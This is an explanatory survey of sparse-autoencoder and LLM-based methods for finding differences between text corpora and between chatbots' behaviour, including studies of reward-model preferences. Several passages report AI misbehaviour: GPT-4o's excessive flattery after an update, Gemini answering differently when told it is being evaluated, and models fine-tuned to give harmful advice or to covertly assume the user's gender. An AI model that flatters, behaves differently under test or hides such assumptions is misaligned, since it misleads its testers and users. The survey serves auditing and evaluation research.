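Jiang and colleagues first tested the ranking of latents on corpora with known differences. In one test, they compared film descriptions from a single genre with 500 random descriptions from outside it. In the other, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, and they compared each rewritten set with the originals. They took the five latents that differed most and used their ready-made descriptions. GPT-5 scored how well the descriptions matched the true genre or tone, on the scale Movva and colleagues used for Wikipedia categories, which gives 0.5 for a related meaning. The mean score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

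The top latent's description sometimes matched the rewrite directly. For answers rewritten in a casual tone, it was "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". For answers rewritten to be organized, it was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which counted as related.

The half-marks make the averages hard to interpret. A mean of 0.75 could come from equal numbers of exact and related matches, or from three exact matches for every complete miss. Some "related" matches are also much more useful than others. The top latent for romance films responded to "will they/won't they" plots, which make the genre easy to guess. But someone who saw only the latent about questions and answers would probably conclude that the rewritten texts were more educational. The scoring prompt was also lenient. In one of its worked examples, "uses archaic and poetic diction" counts as related to the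 Korean language.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked for one sentence on the main difference. It scored 0.90 on genres, better than the SAE, and 0.78 on tones, about as well as the SAE. It did this even though the SAE apparently had five chances to its one, because the scoring prompt credits the closest match in a list. But genre and tone affect almost every document in a set, so this test does not cover differences that affect few documents, which are harder to find.

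### Asking a language model for the difference

Researchers used language models to compare corpora before they used SAEs to do so. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used two models. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so they showed it five texts from each corpus and had it complete a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. They repeated this with other samples until they had 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then tested each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each corpus, by judging which text fitted the description better. The method returned the five best candidates.

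They evaluated the system on 54 classification datasets whose categories people had already described. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 alone came close to the human description on 7% of the datasets. Training it for the task and adding the second model raised this to 61%, and the system reached 76% with the largest GPT-3. The system also corrected the human description of a well-known dataset, which several research groups had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. It described the objective sentences as film plot summaries and the subjective ones as quotes from film reviews, which is how the dataset's creators had collected them.

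Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a statement of what the user wants to know, such as how the side effects of two drugs differ. They score a proposed description $h$ by

$$V(h) = E_{x \sim A}[T(h, x)] - E_{x \sim B}[T(h, x)]$$

where $T(h,x)$, between 0 and 1, is how certain human raters are that $h$ is true of text $x$. If every rating is 0 or 1, this is the same difference in frequency that Jiang and colleagues obtain from their judge. The two approaches differ in the order of the steps. A language model proposes descriptions from a few texts and then counts how often they apply, whereas the SAE procedure counts first, over all the texts, and describes only the latents that differ.

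The 2023 system produced 3,296 differences across 675 problems. Human checks were expensive, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 promising differences and paid about $1,500 to have people test them on held-out texts. Thirteen were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For example, reviewers of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary complained about legroom more often than reviewers of Air Canada itself. The difference was 38 points according to the model that tested the hypotheses, but 16 according to human ratings. The other four differences that the paper discusses in detail were also smaller according to human ratings.

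The model's errors may explain part of this gap. Chance could also contribute, because the model made its estimates on the same texts that suggested the hypotheses, and differences enlarged by chance are more likely to be noticed. Jiang and colleagues' judge also marks the same documents in which the SAE found the differences, so their verified differences may be somewhat too large.

### What each approach can miss

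A small sample often contains no example of the property that distinguishes the two corpora. If 10% of one corpus and 2% of the other have a property, five random texts from the first corpus will all lack it 59% of the time. The 2022 system reduced this problem by drawing 30 sets of samples and favouring texts that a classifier could easily assign to one corpus. Newer models can read far more text, but it is still difficult for them to notice that something is slightly more common in one corpus without counting. This may be why giving GPT-4.1 more texts did not reliably improve its hypotheses about congressional bills.

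To get around the limit on context, Jiang and colleagues built two stronger baselines, in which a language model compared the documents pair by pair, then either summarized or clustered the differences. This covers the whole dataset, but specific differences can get lost when the model condenses thousands of notes into ten hypotheses. In finding what distinguished one language model's answers from those of nine others, the SAE's hypotheses passed the judge's test more often than either baseline's and applied uniquely to a larger share of that model's answers. With only two sets of answers, hypotheses from the SAE and the baselines passed about equally often, and the SAE's coverage was similar or slightly worse.

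The SAE's token savings over the baselines were also greatest with many corpora. Generating hypotheses for the comparisons with nine other models took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and at least 25.3 million with the baselines. A single comparison of two models took 0.7 million with the SAE and at least 1.3 million with the baselines. The reader model's activations for a document can be reused in every later comparison, whereas the baselines have to process the document again.

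An SAE misses any difference that its latents don't represent. Even when latents do represent a property, the difference may be split among so many latents that each shows only a small part of it. If one corpus is more sarcastic and 20 latents each capture a different kind of sarcasm, each might differ by only two percentage points, and the threshold would remove them all. Marking latents as present or absent also hides differences in amount, such as one joke per page versus ten.

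Language models can propose any difference they can describe, but in Jiang and colleagues' comparisons the models tended to suggest broad qualities such as flawed reasoning, while the SAE found narrower habits such as asking a clarifying question. The two kinds of hypothesis complement each other, and an analyst can test both with the same judge.

### What separates human from machine writing?

Teachers, editors and conference organizers already make decisions about people using detectors that distinguish machine writing from human writing. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares the two kinds of text on attributes chosen beforehand, including formal language and a neutral tone. SAE latents let researchers compare texts without choosing attributes first. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and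 colleagues searched the SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B for ones that distinguish machine text, and studied how they vary by subject and by the model that wrote the text.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) turned such latents into a detector whose decisions people can inspect. They took SAE activations from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and max-pooled them over each document. A language model described each latent, then used the description to guess how strongly 50 documents activated it. They kept only latents whose guessed and true activations had a rank correlation of at least 0.7. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty combines these latents into a prediction, and its weights show which latents contributed most.

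They trained the detectors on 610,000 documents from COLING, a collection that includes text from 41 language models. They then tested them on similar documents and on three less familiar sets. The table gives the AUC for the similar documents and two of the less familiar sets.

| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test set | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned to detect machine text | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
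| About 930 features of grammar and style | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Latents from published SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Latents from SAEs trained further on COLING | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Latents from SAEs on the fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The fine-tuned model was best on similar texts. On less familiar texts, the best detector used SAEs trained further on COLING texts, with Gemma itself left unchanged. This is a good result for SAEs on a concept known in advance. However, the main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the unchanged Gemma's activations, and baselines of that kind beat SAEs in earlier detection tests. Dugan and colleagues suspect that Gemma had already learned to represent machine text before fine-tuning. If so, a probe might do just as well.

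They also trained detectors on peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences. The most influential features were very specific. Colons after bold section headings occurred in 11 human reviews and 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o. Human reviewers more often began a sentence with "I" (78,205 human reviews against 10,209 machine reviews) or used "seem" to express an opinion (59,993 against 1,133).

To test whether such features drive the detector's predictions, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. The detector's score usually moved in the expected direction, more consistently for peer reviews than for general text. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

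Every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained on peer reviews was nearly perfect, including the one that used only grammar and style. They take this as a sign that the dataset makes the task artificially easy. Bold headings are a flaw in the data if the purpose is to train a detector, because a detector that relies on them will fail as soon as someone removes the formatting. But they are a real difference between these two sets of reviews, so an analyst describing the sets should report them.

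### Length and topic

Two corpora can differ in length or subject matter for reasons that have nothing to do with the analyst's question, and either can produce differences in many latents. Length matters because max-pooling favours longer documents. If a latent activates independently on a share $p$ of tokens, the chance that it is present in a document of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose that $p$ is 1 in 2,000 in both corpora, but documents are 300 tokens long in one and 800 in the other. The latent is present in 14% of the shorter documents and 33% of the longer ones. The 19-point gap is far above the three-point threshold, even though the rate per token is the same.

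The LLM judge does not remove the effect of document length, because it is also more likely to find a property somewhere in a longer document. The difference between the documents is real, but length explains it. Jiang and colleagues' procedure does not adjust for length, so the analyst has to, for example by comparing only documents of similar length. Cutting every document to the same length also works, but it loses properties that occur at the end, such as a closing offer of help. Rates per token cause the opposite error for anything that occurs once per document, because a single greeting makes up a larger share of a short letter than of a long one.

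A difference in topics can have the same effect. Suppose two newspapers each use slang in 50% of their sports articles and 10% of their other articles. If sport makes up 60% of one paper and 20% of the other, slang appears in 34% of the first paper's articles and 18% of the second's. The difference disappears if we compare the papers' sports articles and their other articles separately. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea by using regression with covariates.

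The COLING detectors may have this weakness. In the version with published SAEs, the most influential features included ones for HTML code and the standard wording of software licences. These indicate where a text came from more than whether a person or a machine wrote it, and could mislead the detector if people and machines contributed different kinds of documents.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested how easily an irrelevant difference can hide a relevant one. They generated 300 pairs of corpora that differed completely in an irrelevant respect, such as language, and often only partly in the respect the user cared about, such as topic. GPT-4 proposed differences and a second model tested them. This method found the relevant difference in 27% of cases when GPT-4's prompt included the user's goal, and in 15% when it didn't. Ranking latents by how much their frequency differs between corpora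 doesn't take a goal into account, so if one corpus were in French and the other in English, latents for those languages would probably come first. An analyst who knows about the irrelevant difference can use the latents' descriptions to find and remove them, or compare only texts in the same language.

When analysts can choose the texts, it is better to prevent the problem. Jiang and colleagues compare language models' answers to the same prompts, which keeps the mix of requests identical, although one model's answers may still be much longer than another's.

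## What do SAE features reveal about how language models behave differently?

Developers usually compare language models by running them on fixed sets of tests. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that these human-written tests can only catch problems that someone has already thought of. For example, GPT-4o flattered its users too much after an update in April 2025. Directly comparing the old and new versions might have exposed the change before release.

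Dataset diffing can compare two models by treating their answers to the same prompts as the two datasets. Researchers need only the answers, so they can study commercial models whose weights are secret. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead use a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features from both models' internal activations. This requires the weights, but it also lets them amplify or suppress a feature to see whether the behaviour changes.

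### What sets one chatbot apart from nine others?

Jiang and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts from ten models: Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Qwen3. They looked for habits unique to Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used an LLM judge to measure how often each model showed them. Every difference below is the target model's rate minus the highest rate among the other nine, in percentage points.

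Grok-4 ended its answers with an open offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, its closest rival, and asked for more context 46 percentage points more often. One prompt, a riddle about eggs in a carton, ended by asking how many eggs had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket until then, gave answers for two possible readings, and invited the user to clarify.

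The paper's best-known finding is that Grok-4 "clarifies ambiguities" 20 points more often than the other models. However, none of the verified hypotheses in the full list uses that wording. The closest are asking for context (46 points) and admitting that it may have misunderstood the user (19 points). The finding is probably right in substance, but its size depends on which of these behaviours counts as clarifying.

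GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used tables 38 points more often than the next-highest model. Its answers also contained corrupted characters 35 points more often, though the model may not be the cause, because software can also corrupt characters when storing or displaying text. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!" 51 points more often than any other model, the largest difference in the study.

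All ten models date from 2025. Behaviors like these can change from one version to the next, so the results may not apply to later models.

The same procedure can show how further training changed a model. LLaVA-Next processes both images and text, and its language component was fine-tuned from an older open model, Vicuna-7B. Jiang and colleagues found that, on text prompts, LLaVA-Next sometimes inserted words such as "everybody" and "nobody" where they made no sense. In one case it politely declined a sexual request and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker". They put the difference between the two models at 8.6 points.

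The full list again has a different version, a hypothesis that LLaVA-Next appeals to common knowledge or claims that everyone agrees, with a difference of 16 points. This probably came from the same stray words. If so, the language model that wrote the description wrongly labeled a glitch as a style of argument, and the judge accepted it. Reading a few of the answers would reveal the mistake.

### Does a model behave differently when told it is being evaluated?

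A safety test is misleading if the model behaves differently during the test. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems with no system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message), then repeated them with the system prompt "You are being evaluated". With this prompt, its answers included the problem's objective 23 percentage points more often and a structured, step-by-step analysis 22 percentage points more often.

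Jiang and colleagues also tried the system prompt "You are being deployed in production", which had a similar effect. Compared with no system prompt, answers broke the problem into steps 18 points more often and stated a plan 17 points more often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gemini responds to evaluation in particular. Perhaps any short statement about the situation makes it more formal. They compared each prompt only with no system prompt. To isolate the effect of evaluation, they would have to compare the two prompts with each other or add a neutral one such as "You are answering a question".

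### Trends over five OpenAI models

Jiang and colleagues also looked for trends across successive OpenAI models. They collected answers to 1,000 general chat prompts from each of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept only the latents whose frequency rose with every release, and ranked these by how much it rose from the first model to the last. A language model then wrote new descriptions for the top 50, and an LLM judge checked the resulting hypotheses against the answers.

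Later models used more hyphenated compounds, organised more of their answers as lists, and more often acknowledged trade-offs or criticisms when explaining something. They also offered personalised help more often, starting with GPT-4.1.

Requiring a rise at every step still lets some false trends through. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so a latent whose frequency varies at random has a 1 in 120 chance of rising at every step. Among 65,536 latents, that could produce more than 500 false trends. Ranking latents by the size of the increase and checking them with a judge should remove most of these. The rule also excludes real changes that later reversed, such as a habit that peaked with GPT-4o.

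Some model behaviors appear only in response to certain requests. To find them, Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of latents, one active in the prompt and one in the answer, that occurred together more often than expected by chance, and increasingly so with each new model. This left about 70 pairs, and they chose one largely because it interested them. Its prompt latent concerned role-play, and its answer latent was described as "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". After examining answers that activated the answer latent, they revised its description to the personification of objects and settings.

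They then tested the hypothesis on new data. GPT-4o wrote 185 role-play prompts, all five models answered them, and a judge marked whether each answer personified objects. Later generations did so more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. This is stronger evidence than there is for the four general trends, because the test didn't reuse the answers that suggested the hypothesis. But GPT-4o was told to write prompts that encourage "immersive storytelling", so the rate might be lower for ordinary role-play.

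### Where does one model predict better than another?

A language model's answers don't show the probability it assigns to every possible next word. It can also assign these probabilities in text that people wrote, and *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses them to find the kinds of text that one model predicts better than another.

They represent each word $w$ in a large collection by 770 numbers:

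$$x_w = (e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2})$$

Here $e_w$ is a 768-number embedding of the word in its context, from the Longformer model, and $p_{w,1}$ and $p_{w,2}$ are the probabilities that the two compared models assign to the word, given the text before it. If a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's probability is the product of the token probabilities. For example, if a model gives the two parts of "carn't" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.8, the whole word's probability is 0.008.

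Only two of the 770 numbers in each of these vectors are probabilities, so an SAE could reconstruct the vectors fairly well while ignoring them. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scale up the probabilities until they make up 70% of the vector's magnitude. This encourages the SAE to learn latents that combine a type of context with a pattern of performance, such as "archaic spelling, which the second model predicts better". Their SAE uses BatchTopK and has 3,000 latents, of which 50 are active per word on average.

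For each latent, Tjuatja and Neubig look at up to 50 of the words that activate it most. They keep the latent if the median difference between the two models' probabilities for those words exceeds 0.1, or if the median ratio exceeds $e$, about 2.7. The ratio matters for rare words. If one model gives an unusual spelling a probability of 0.006 and the other gives it 0.001, the difference is only 0.005, but the ratio is 6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then describes the words that activate each remaining latent, checks its description in a second round, and rejects groups with nothing in common. Tjuatja and Neubig correct some descriptions by hand and discard others.

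Researchers applied the method to two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, using about 80 million words of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. The 13-billion-parameter models were better than the 7-billion ones at archaic spellings and dialect, but the smaller Llama was better at sequences of tabs in stories. The version of OLMo trained for chat was better than its base model at set phrases such as "have a word with" and "so much the better".

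These details can contradict a model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text on average (lower is better). The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9, much worse than the base model's 9.9, yet 17 of the 26 features that separated the two favoured the chat version. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed in perplexity by less than 0.1, but comparisons between the two families produced the most features that separated models. Many of these concerned formatting, such as tabs, quotation marks and HTML.

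A model that predicts a word better in existing text may not write it more often. To test this, Tjuatja and Neubig sampled 500 unprompted texts from each of the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama and OLMo, and counted eight strings taken from the features. Six differed significantly in the predicted direction. If we apply the Bonferroni correction for eight tests, only three remain significant: Llama wrote more tabs and more "https", and OLMo wrote more commas. The old spelling "to-morrow" was too rare to test, but in a larger set of 5,000 texts it occurred 20 times in Llama's texts and never in OLMo's.

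BehaviorBox requires each model's probabilities for a given text, so it can't compare chatbots from their answers alone. It also needs a new SAE for every pair of models, since the probabilities are part of the input. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the results mainly by inspection and did not compare the SAE with a simpler method, such as sorting words by the difference in probability and asking a language model what the most extreme ones have in common.

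### Can a language model do the same job?

Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with the two baselines that cluster or summarise a language model's notes on paired answers. They report that the SAE's hypotheses had larger verified differences on average, and that the baselines used two to eight times as many tokens. The table shows the largest verified difference, in points, that each method found.

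| Comparison | SAE | Notes, clustered | Notes, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 against nine others | 46.3 | 46.1 | 17.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B against nine others | 38.1 | 34.6 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro against nine others | 50.9 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 15.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Deployment prompt against none | 18.2 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Evaluation prompt against none | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.1 |

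The SAE led in all six rows, but the clustering baseline was within four points in four of them. For Grok-4, both methods found the same habit of inviting the user to continue the conversation. The baseline also found that GPT-OSS-120B included a short "TL;DR" summary 17 points more often than the next-highest model, a habit the SAE missed.

The SAE most clearly outperformed the clustering baseline on Gemini 2.5 Pro because its hypothesis was more precise. It specified the openings "Of course!" and "Certainly!", while the baseline's hypothesis described a conversational and often appreciative opening. Some of the other nine models also fit the baseline's description, which reduced the difference between them and Gemini to 13 points, but the SAE's wording excludes most of them.

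Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated the comparison of methods with a better baseline and new measures. Their baseline and those of Jiang and colleagues all build on VibeCheck, an earlier method by Dunlap and colleagues. In the new baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The program then replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" become the same statement. It clusters the statements by their embeddings, and Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis.

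The last step restores the model names and counts how many statements in each cluster are about each model. If a cluster about verbosity contains 100 statements and 80 are about Model A, the hypothesis becomes "Model A is more verbose". The program discards clusters in which neither model accounts for at least 65% of the statements. This removes traits that vary from answer to answer but aren't consistently more common in one model.

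Kempf and colleagues also changed the SAE method. Jiang and colleagues had given the reader model only the answers, but the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" Kempf and colleagues therefore included the prompt, while still taking latents only from the answer's tokens. They allowed 40 hypotheses instead of ten, to roughly match the number from their baseline, and had a language model rewrite both methods' hypotheses in the same style.

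### What makes a hypothesis about two models good?

Kempf and colleagues argue that a useful hypothesis should hold for new prompts, tell a practitioner something interesting, and be neither too narrow nor too vague. They test the first requirement on 500 held-out prompts. A judge sees both answers, without knowing which model the hypothesis favours, and decides which one fits it better or whether it applies to neither. If $n_+$ is the number of prompts on which the judge picks the predicted model, $n_-$ the number on which it picks the other, and $n$ the total, then

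$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

A single difference score, like the one Jiang and colleagues use, mixes the two:

$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{n} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always comes from the predicted model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every case but comes from the predicted model only 55% of the time. The first could be a rare and dangerous behaviour, while the second predicts the model barely better than chance.

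For the other two requirements, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is from 1 to 5, and Kempf and colleagues average the three models' ratings on each scale. Abstraction scores are low for a hypothesis about a punctuation mark and high for one about how a model handles uncertainty. A higher abstraction score isn't always better, because a hypothesis such as "produces better responses" is abstract but useless.

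They compared three pairs of models. The first was Qwen-2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such fine-tuning is known to make a model give harmful advice on other subjects. The second was Gemma 2 9B and a version fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The third was the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025, for which nobody had a list of the true differences.

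Both methods noticed the harmful advice, and they often overlapped elsewhere. The table gives accuracy, frequency and abstraction for some differences that both found.

| Difference | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives harmful advice | 100% / 3.4% / 5.0 | 96.5% / 17.2% / 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma answers more briefly | 97.3% / 83.0% / 4.0 | 96.3% / 32.7% / 3.7 |
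| Fine-tuned Gemma repeats itself | 94.1% / 13.6% / 4.0 | 88.6% / 7.0% / 4.0 |
| Gemini preview uses more tables | 96.5% / 11.4% / 3.0 | 95.7% / 9.2% / 1.3 |
| Gemini preview uses more headings and sections | 70.0% / 87.4% / 3.0 | 78.7% / 72.4% / 2.7 |

The perfect accuracy in the first row is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts, so the true figure could be as low as about 80%. The SAE's hypothesis about harmful advice applied to five times as many prompts because it was broader, covering advice that goes against common practice, often as an overconfident shortcut.

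Only the language-model method reported that the fine-tuned Qwen wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. It also reported that this model made up facts. The SAE method was the only one to explicitly report that the Gemini preview used more mathematical notation. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this with a text search, which found equations in 11.1% of the preview's answers and 5.2% of the stable version's. The same kind of search found tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's, close to the judge's estimate.

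Neither method revealed that the fine-tuned Gemma assumed its user was a woman. The model did so on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to elicit this behaviour. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of those 57 from both versions of Gemma. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions. A further test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The choice of prompts therefore limits what any comparison of outputs can find.

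Averaged over all hypotheses, the SAE and language-model methods had similar accuracy on the fine-tuned models, above 87% in each case. Interest was low to moderate for both, averaging between 1.8 and 2.7, with the SAE method slightly ahead on Qwen at 2.7 against 2.2. The consistent difference was in abstraction, where the language-model method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 and the SAE method between 2.4 and 3.5. The SAE method produced hypotheses about connecting words and the characters used to draw tables, which the language-model method almost never did.

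The language-model method's hypotheses also usually passed the judge more often on the prompts used to generate them. This may be partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash both noted the differences between those answers and judged them afterwards.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods perform comparably, but on the Gemini pair the SAE's hypotheses were right 72.3% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the language-model method and 50% for guessing. If the hypotheses had the same frequency, the SAE's difference score would be about two thirds larger. This was the only pair without deliberately induced differences, so it most resembles what someone would face when a company updates its model. However, formatting is easier to judge than style, and one pair is not enough to establish an advantage.

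### Why do the two papers reach different verdicts?

Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, and Kempf and colleagues thank Nick Jiang for his advice, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. The papers' results also conflict less than their abstracts do. Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' study the SAE's hypotheses passed the judge more often and covered more answers only when ten models were compared.

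The baselines also differ. The earlier clustering program always formed ten clusters, and a language model described each from the five notes nearest its centre. The program had no equivalent of the 65% rule, so a cluster could become a hypothesis even if its notes described differences in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues might have found a smaller gap with the later version.

Averaging the difference across hypotheses favours a method that proposes fewer of them. For the evaluation prompt, six of the SAE's hypotheses passed the judge, with an average difference of 18.6 points. Nine of the clustering baseline's passed, with an average of 13.8. The baseline's best six averaged 17.3, so most of the gap came from its three weaker hypotheses, which an analyst could ignore.

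The SAE's cost advantage is smaller with two models than with ten, and it is also less certain than it looks from the token counts. Kempf and colleagues report no costs. Jiang and colleagues counted tokens, not prices, and about half of the SAE's tokens in the comparison of LLaVA-Next and Vicuna went through a 70-billion-parameter reader model that the analyst has to run or rent. The counts also leave out the tokens used to verify hypotheses. The ten models' answers came to about 2.4 million tokens, so a judge that reads every answer once for each of ten hypotheses processes at least 24 million tokens, whichever method proposed the hypotheses. The judge in Kempf and colleagues' study handles up to ten hypotheses at once, which avoids most of this repeated reading.

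A more durable advantage is that the reader model processes each answer only once, and the result can be reused in every comparison. To compare every pair among ten models, a method that reads answers side by side has to process each answer nine times, once for each of the other models.

Methods without an SAE can also pick up small habits, such as Gemini's "Of course!". Kempf and colleagues tried one that finds the tokens where two models' probabilities differ most, has both models continue from there, and asks a language model to describe the differences. It too found mostly formatting, such as one Gemini version using headings where the other used bold text. An analyst who wants to know how one update changed a chatbot's general behaviour would do better to start with the language-model method, which needs no reader model and found the shorter answers and invented facts that the SAE missed.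 The case for an SAE is stronger when the analyst tracks many models over time or needs to know exactly which words and symbols have changed.

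## What do human preference data and reward models turn out to reward?

Some of a chatbot's habits come from the people who rated its answers. Developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a rater chose. They then train the chatbot to write the kind of response that raters choose. Raters can't keep up with the number of responses a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate them. They take a language model and replace its output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that gives a single score $r$. The standard method assumes that the probability of a rater choosing response A over response B is

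$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

and adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, whether the scores are 5 and 4 or −3 and −4.

A reward model can predict well which response people will choose without explaining why, because its score doesn't show whether the response was accurate, polite or merely long. Researchers have tested the influence of particular properties, such as length, flattery and overconfidence, but they had to think of each one before testing it. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues use an SAE to generate a list of candidate properties from the data.

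### From an activation to a win rate

They distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a way the two responses in a pair consistently differ, regardless of which one the rater chose. An expressed preference is a difference that predicts the rater's choice. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the ratings can't show whether raters like formality. Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can examine them before paying raters.

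To find the measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues train their 32-latent SAE on the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The loss includes the error from reconstructing this difference with only the first eight latents, which encourages the SAE to learn both general and specific differences. GPT-5 then describes each latent based on five response pairs from the top 5% of that latent's activations. They keep only the latents whose descriptions pass the fidelity test.

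To find the expressed preferences, they fit a logistic regression for each remaining latent:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the latent's activation is positive (A has more of the property) and 0 if it is negative (B has more). The analysis excludes pairs with zero activation. The control $\ell$ is the difference in word count, in standard deviations. Raters often prefer longer responses, so without this control any property typical of long responses would look popular. The reported effect is the average change in A's predicted chance of winning when $D$ goes from 0 to 1 and $\ell$ stays fixed.

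One latent in votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, is described as "refuses user's request". Suppose response A declines to write a sexual story and response B writes it. The SAE turns the difference between their embeddings into an activation of, say, +2.1, so $D = 1$. Suppose the regression gives $\alpha = 0.64$, $\beta = -1.28$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. These values are invented, but they reproduce the published effect. If the responses are equally long, A wins with probability $\sigma(-0.64)$, or 34.5%. If B had refused instead, A would have won with probability $\sigma(0.64)$, or 65.5%. The effect of refusing is the difference, −31 percentage points. Subtracting 31 points from 50% would wrongly suggest that refusals win only 19% of the time.

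Now suppose that A, the refusal, is also one standard deviation shorter than B, as a refusal may well be. A's chance of winning falls to 24% and B's rises to 76%, a gap of 52 points. If B refused instead and A were still shorter by the same amount, A would win 53% of the time, which is 29 points higher. Refusing therefore accounts for 29 of the 52 points, and length for the other 23.

### Do the latents capture what raters cared about?

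Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets. They removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether mathematics or code is right. On five of the datasets, they compared how well three models predict the raters' choices: a regression on the latents' activations, a regression on the embedding differences, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the AUC of each.

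| Dataset | SAE latents | Embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the latents achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, although only about four are active per pair. The figure ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. On HH-RLHF, most of the loss occurs before the SAE, between the reward model and the embeddings. One reason may be that the embeddings cover only the responses. When Movva and colleagues let the regression on HH-RLHF use interactions between prompt and response, its AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674. These scores come from the latents'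 activations, and someone who had only the descriptions would probably predict less well.

A second test used explanations that some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices. The SAE had no access to these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, an LLM judge checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active latents' properties. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive latents. The judge ignored direction, so a rater's praise for a response's attention to the environment would match a sustainability latent even if that latent lowers win rates. The test therefore supports the claim that the latents identify what raters noticed, but not that the regression has the right sign. The high rate for inactive latents also suggests that some descriptions are broad enough to fit many explanations.

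Movva and colleagues also took the ten strongest features from each of five datasets and asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate the 47 that were statistically significant. By majority vote, all 47 were clear and 41 helped in understanding what people prefer. The paper calls this a basic "sniff test", which is a fair description because there were only three raters and they gave yes-or-no answers.

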